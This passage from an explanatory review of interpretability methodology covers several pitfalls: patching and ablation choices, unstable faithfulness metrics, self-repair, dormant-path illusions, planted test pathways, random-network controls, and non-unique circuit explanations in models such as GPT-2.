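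Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend using replacements that produce ordinary sentences and measuring effects by logit differences rather than probabilities. They also advise patching single layers before groups, because patching five layers together gave a peak 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. They don't claim results obtained with noise are false. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise.

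Even with these precautions, the result of a patching experiment depends on which two prompts are compared, because patching finds what carries the difference between them. Changing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while changing both names at the start of the sentence revealed all three with almost every technique. A claim based on patching is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompts.

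### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness of 87% for their circuit for this task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) remeasured it with different methods in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The score rose when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of with averages, and when they ablated at every token position instead of only where the circuit's description called for it. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit gave a median well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit usually gave the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the whole model did.

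The faithfulness score also depends on whether researchers average the logit gaps before computing a percentage or compute a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose that the full model's logit gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the gaps first gives a faithfulness of 100%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. With the real circuit, Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The average can therefore be good even when the circuit behaves differently from the model on many sentences, so researchers should report the spread as well.

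Whether a connection counts as part of a circuit can depend on how it is ablated. Miller and colleagues showed this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so that the right answer is known. One program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". In the compiled model, an attention head uses only the tokens' positions from one of its connections. Setting that connection to zero removes the positions and breaks the program, but replacing its value with the value from another text does no harm, because the positions are the same in both texts.

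An earlier evaluation tested three automatic methods for finding circuits. One ablates connections in turn, another trains a mask, and the third estimates effects from gradients. All three seemed to fall short, but the evaluation compared their results with the correct circuits for zero ablation, while the methods used or approximated replacement ablation. Miller and colleagues instead used the correct circuits for the matching type of ablation and adapted two of the methods to score connections. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly in both programs tested. The earlier evaluation was therefore unfair to the methods, but circuits are much easier to find in a tiny compiled program than in a trained network.

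The ablation should fit the claim being tested. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to explain why GPT-2 predicts a name at all, and replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences, as Wang and colleagues did, to explain why it chooses Mary over John.

### Other components can compensate

An ablation can also miss a component because others compensate for its removal, as GPT-2's backup heads did when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda, which found that the amount of this self-repair varies between inputs. For example, if a head contributes 3 to a score and later heads add back 2 when it is missing, ablating it lowers the score by only 1, a third of its normal contribution.

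An ablation can also make a component seem more important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region disrupted their singing immediately, but permanently destroying the region caused only short-lived problems. The sudden loss had presumably disrupted other regions that could function without it. Similarly, a large effect from ablating part of a network may partly reflect disruption to later layers.

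Researchers can guard against compensation by ablating suspected backups together with the component and recording how later components respond. They can also hold the later heads at their normal activations, which would reveal the full contribution of 3 in the example. But this puts the network into a combination of states it might never reach on its own, which causes other problems.

### Patches that open an unused path

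Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input to its output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Neuron $h_1$ varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. Neuron $h_2$ would affect the output, but it is always zero. The signal goes through $h_3$. The table shows the results of patching from input 5 into input 1.

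| Direction patched | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along a mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$ works perfectly, even though patching either neuron alone does nothing. The two inputs differ in $h_1$, so they also differ along the mixture. The patch spreads that difference over both neurons, which activates $h_2$. A method that searches for whichever direction has the desired effect, such as distributed alignment search (DAS), can find this mixture and identify it as the direction that represents the input.

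Makelov and colleagues then looked for a real case in GPT-2 small. To choose between the names, the model uses a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to find one direction for this signal in the neurons of MLP layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had not found MLP layer 8 to matter. Each percentage is how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

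| What the researchers patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, removing the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero eliminates most of the effect, and patching the entire layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual stream direction passes both checks, where the part removed is the part that has no effect on the name movers. MLP layers are especially prone to this problem because they have about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in GPT-2's layer have no effect on its output.

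The same algebra may explain why a fact can be edited in a layer that doesn't seem to store it. Hase and colleagues found that a small change to such a layer's MLP weights could make a model give a new answer, such as Rome for the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues show that this kind of edit is nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction, which can work by activating a dormant path. Being able to change a fact in a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer normally supplies it.

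*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". It applies the check to $h_3$, which does carry the signal. Removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check seems to reject the right answer.

This counterexample depends on using a vector shorter than length 1. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, which makes the output 5 again. But the mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$ also gives 5 when scaled to length 1, so the check doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction take the role of the faithful one. The toy network therefore shows how the problem can arise, but the case for calling it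 an illusion has to rest on larger models.

Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the signal, so patching one would rarely change the answer by itself. That seems reasonable, and the contrast between 46.7% for one direction and −8% for the whole layer still needs explaining. The direction is useful for controlling the model but misleading as an account of how GPT-2 normally chooses a name.

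### Right answers from planted mechanisms

Interventions can put a network into states that ordinary inputs don't produce, and activating dormant paths is one consequence. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows how easily this happens. If normal activations fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which is outside the disc. The paper finds that DAS, sparse autoencoders and patches based on average differences cause such departures from normal activations. Many are harmless because later layers ignore them, so a departure doesn't by itself discredit an experiment.

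Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether one can recognise the harmful cases. They added hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed later activations out of their natural range. Switching a pathway off showed whether a successful intervention had depended on it.

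When DAS was trained on these altered models to swap "he" and "she", 81–100% of its successes got most of their effect from the planted pathways, provided those pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. Two measures of how far the patched activations were from normal ones failed to identify these false successes. They scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so by these measures the misleading patches tended to be closer to normal activations than the sound ones.

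Liu and Chen's own check forces neurons further downstream back into the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. This scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. A refined version helped in most of those cases. Preventing DAS from using planted pathways may be easier than detecting them. In GPT-2, penalising DAS for producing abnormal later activations reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on such pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

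These pathways were strong by design, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models mislead researchers. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual neurons leaving their natural range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one version of DAS on subject–verb agreement, but Liu and Chen had deliberately prevented that version from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The low figures are reassuring about out-of-range neurons, but they are much weaker evidence about abnormal combinations of neurons that are each within their natural range.

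### Structure in networks that learned nothing

A method can also produce a convincing result where there is nothing to find. Sparse autoencoders yield plausible features from random transformers, and nonlinear alignment maps fit an algorithm to untrained Pythia models. Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of GPT-2's MLP layer with random matrices and found a direction in it with a stronger effect than the original one. They also cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that a popular family of methods for highlighting the pixels behind an image classifier's decision gave similar results whether or not the classifier had been trained.

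The obvious control is to repeat the whole procedure on a random network, including any search or training of a map. For a method that measures effects on a task, it can be more informative to randomise only one layer, because a completely random model can't do the task. Better results on the trained network than on the random one show that the method detects something training produced, but the researcher may still have described it incorrectly.

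### When many explanations pass

Even perfect results on every test may not single out one explanation. In the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively, each working sub-network had hundreds of logical interpretations on average. They found these by listing every way to divide each neuron's activations into 0 and 1 so that the neuron acted as a logic gate, then keeping the assignments that were consistent from layer to layer.

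For example, in the XOR network with nine constants, neuron $a$ has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. Splitting these values at 0.5 makes $a$ mean "at least one input is on", and splitting them at 1.5 makes it mean "both are on". The second interpretation fails because neuron $b$ also means "both are on", and the two labels together can't distinguish (0, 0) from (0, 1), which need different outputs. In a larger network, another neuron can distinguish these inputs, so more interpretations remain possible.

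In a separate search for alignments with proposed algorithms, Méloux and colleagues tried only two of the 56 XOR formulas that the network in this example might have implemented. In other networks, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of these networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one gate-by-gate interpretation. The last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s contained 3,209 valid circuits.

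The totals somewhat overstate the disagreement because they count the same algorithm in two places in the network as two explanations. The location matters to someone planning to edit the network, but it may not matter to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts or controls the network well enough for a given purpose. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the same system in different terms and make the same predictions. This reply works as long as the explanations agree in every case that matters for that purpose. Two explanations of a language model might agree on every prompt tested but disagree on an unfamiliar one, where we would need to know which is right.

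The other reply is to set stricter criteria for explanations. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments, and one extra neuron seems a weak reason to reject an explanation. Méloux and colleagues think a more promising criterion is that an explanation cover all of the network's states and give causal reasons for whatever it leaves out. One can also require an explanation to yield a compact proof of the network's accuracy, which it can't do merely by fitting the data.

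Sun and Toneva avoid the choice by asking only whether two networks share an interpretation. For each of their hand-written algorithms, they made 100 transformers with different architectures and weights, using Gupta and colleagues' (2024) technique for building networks with known circuits. For real language models, they instead created variants by altering components outside the circuits that earlier studies had identified. If several circuits fit equally well, the result may depend on which one those studies reported.

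They also compared GPT-2's ordinary text prediction with its method for naming parts of speech. The similarity was 0.48 across all tokens and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which makes sense if predicting those depends mainly on grammar. But nobody knows the true similarity between the two methods, so this is a much weaker test than the one with hand-written algorithms.

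### From decodable to stable

No single test is enough, so it helps to specify which claim each kind of evidence supports. Hu and colleagues set out principles for this, and the name-position signal that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's residual stream is a good example to apply them to.

The signal is *decodable* because activations along one direction clearly separate sentences in which the repeated name came first from those in which it came second. With suitable controls on the probe, this is enough to conclude that the activations contain the information, but the model might not use it.

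GPT-2's answer also depends on this signal. Patching that direction makes the model give the wrong name 74.8% of the time, and the effect persists under the checks for a dormant path. Many functions could produce this dependence. For example, the direction might control where later heads attend, or it might raise one name's score directly.

To establish a causal role, researchers have to say what operation the component performs and what else should be true if it does. If the direction signals which name the name movers should attend to, it should resemble the direction to which their attention is most sensitive. The cosine between the two is 0.78, whereas for random directions it would typically be only about 0.03 from zero. This supports a specific account of what the signal does, but doesn't explain where the signal comes from or whether another route could replace it.

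*Organisation* concerns how such roles depend on one another. In GPT-2, the S-inhibition heads write to this direction and the name movers read from it. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice, in which activity in both halves of the brain predicts the animal's next movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Together, the results suggest that either side can keep the plan and restore it to the other, which neither result would show alone. Such evidence justifies a claim about a mechanism, but only under the conditions tested.

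The last question is *stability*, or whether the result holds across inputs and models. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so the signal isn't tied to particular words. But Sun and Toneva cite studies in which GPT-2 small and medium used the same circuit for this task, while Pythia models of all sizes used a different one. The evidence therefore supports a claim about GPT-2 but not about language models in general.

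Hu and colleagues treat these steps as ones researchers may need to repeat. Larger Pythia models implement the same algorithm with more components, so a description in terms of particular heads changes with model size. A result like that leads researchers to reconsider whether the attention head was the right unit to study. At every step, the evidence also depends on the choice of corruption, ablation and metric.
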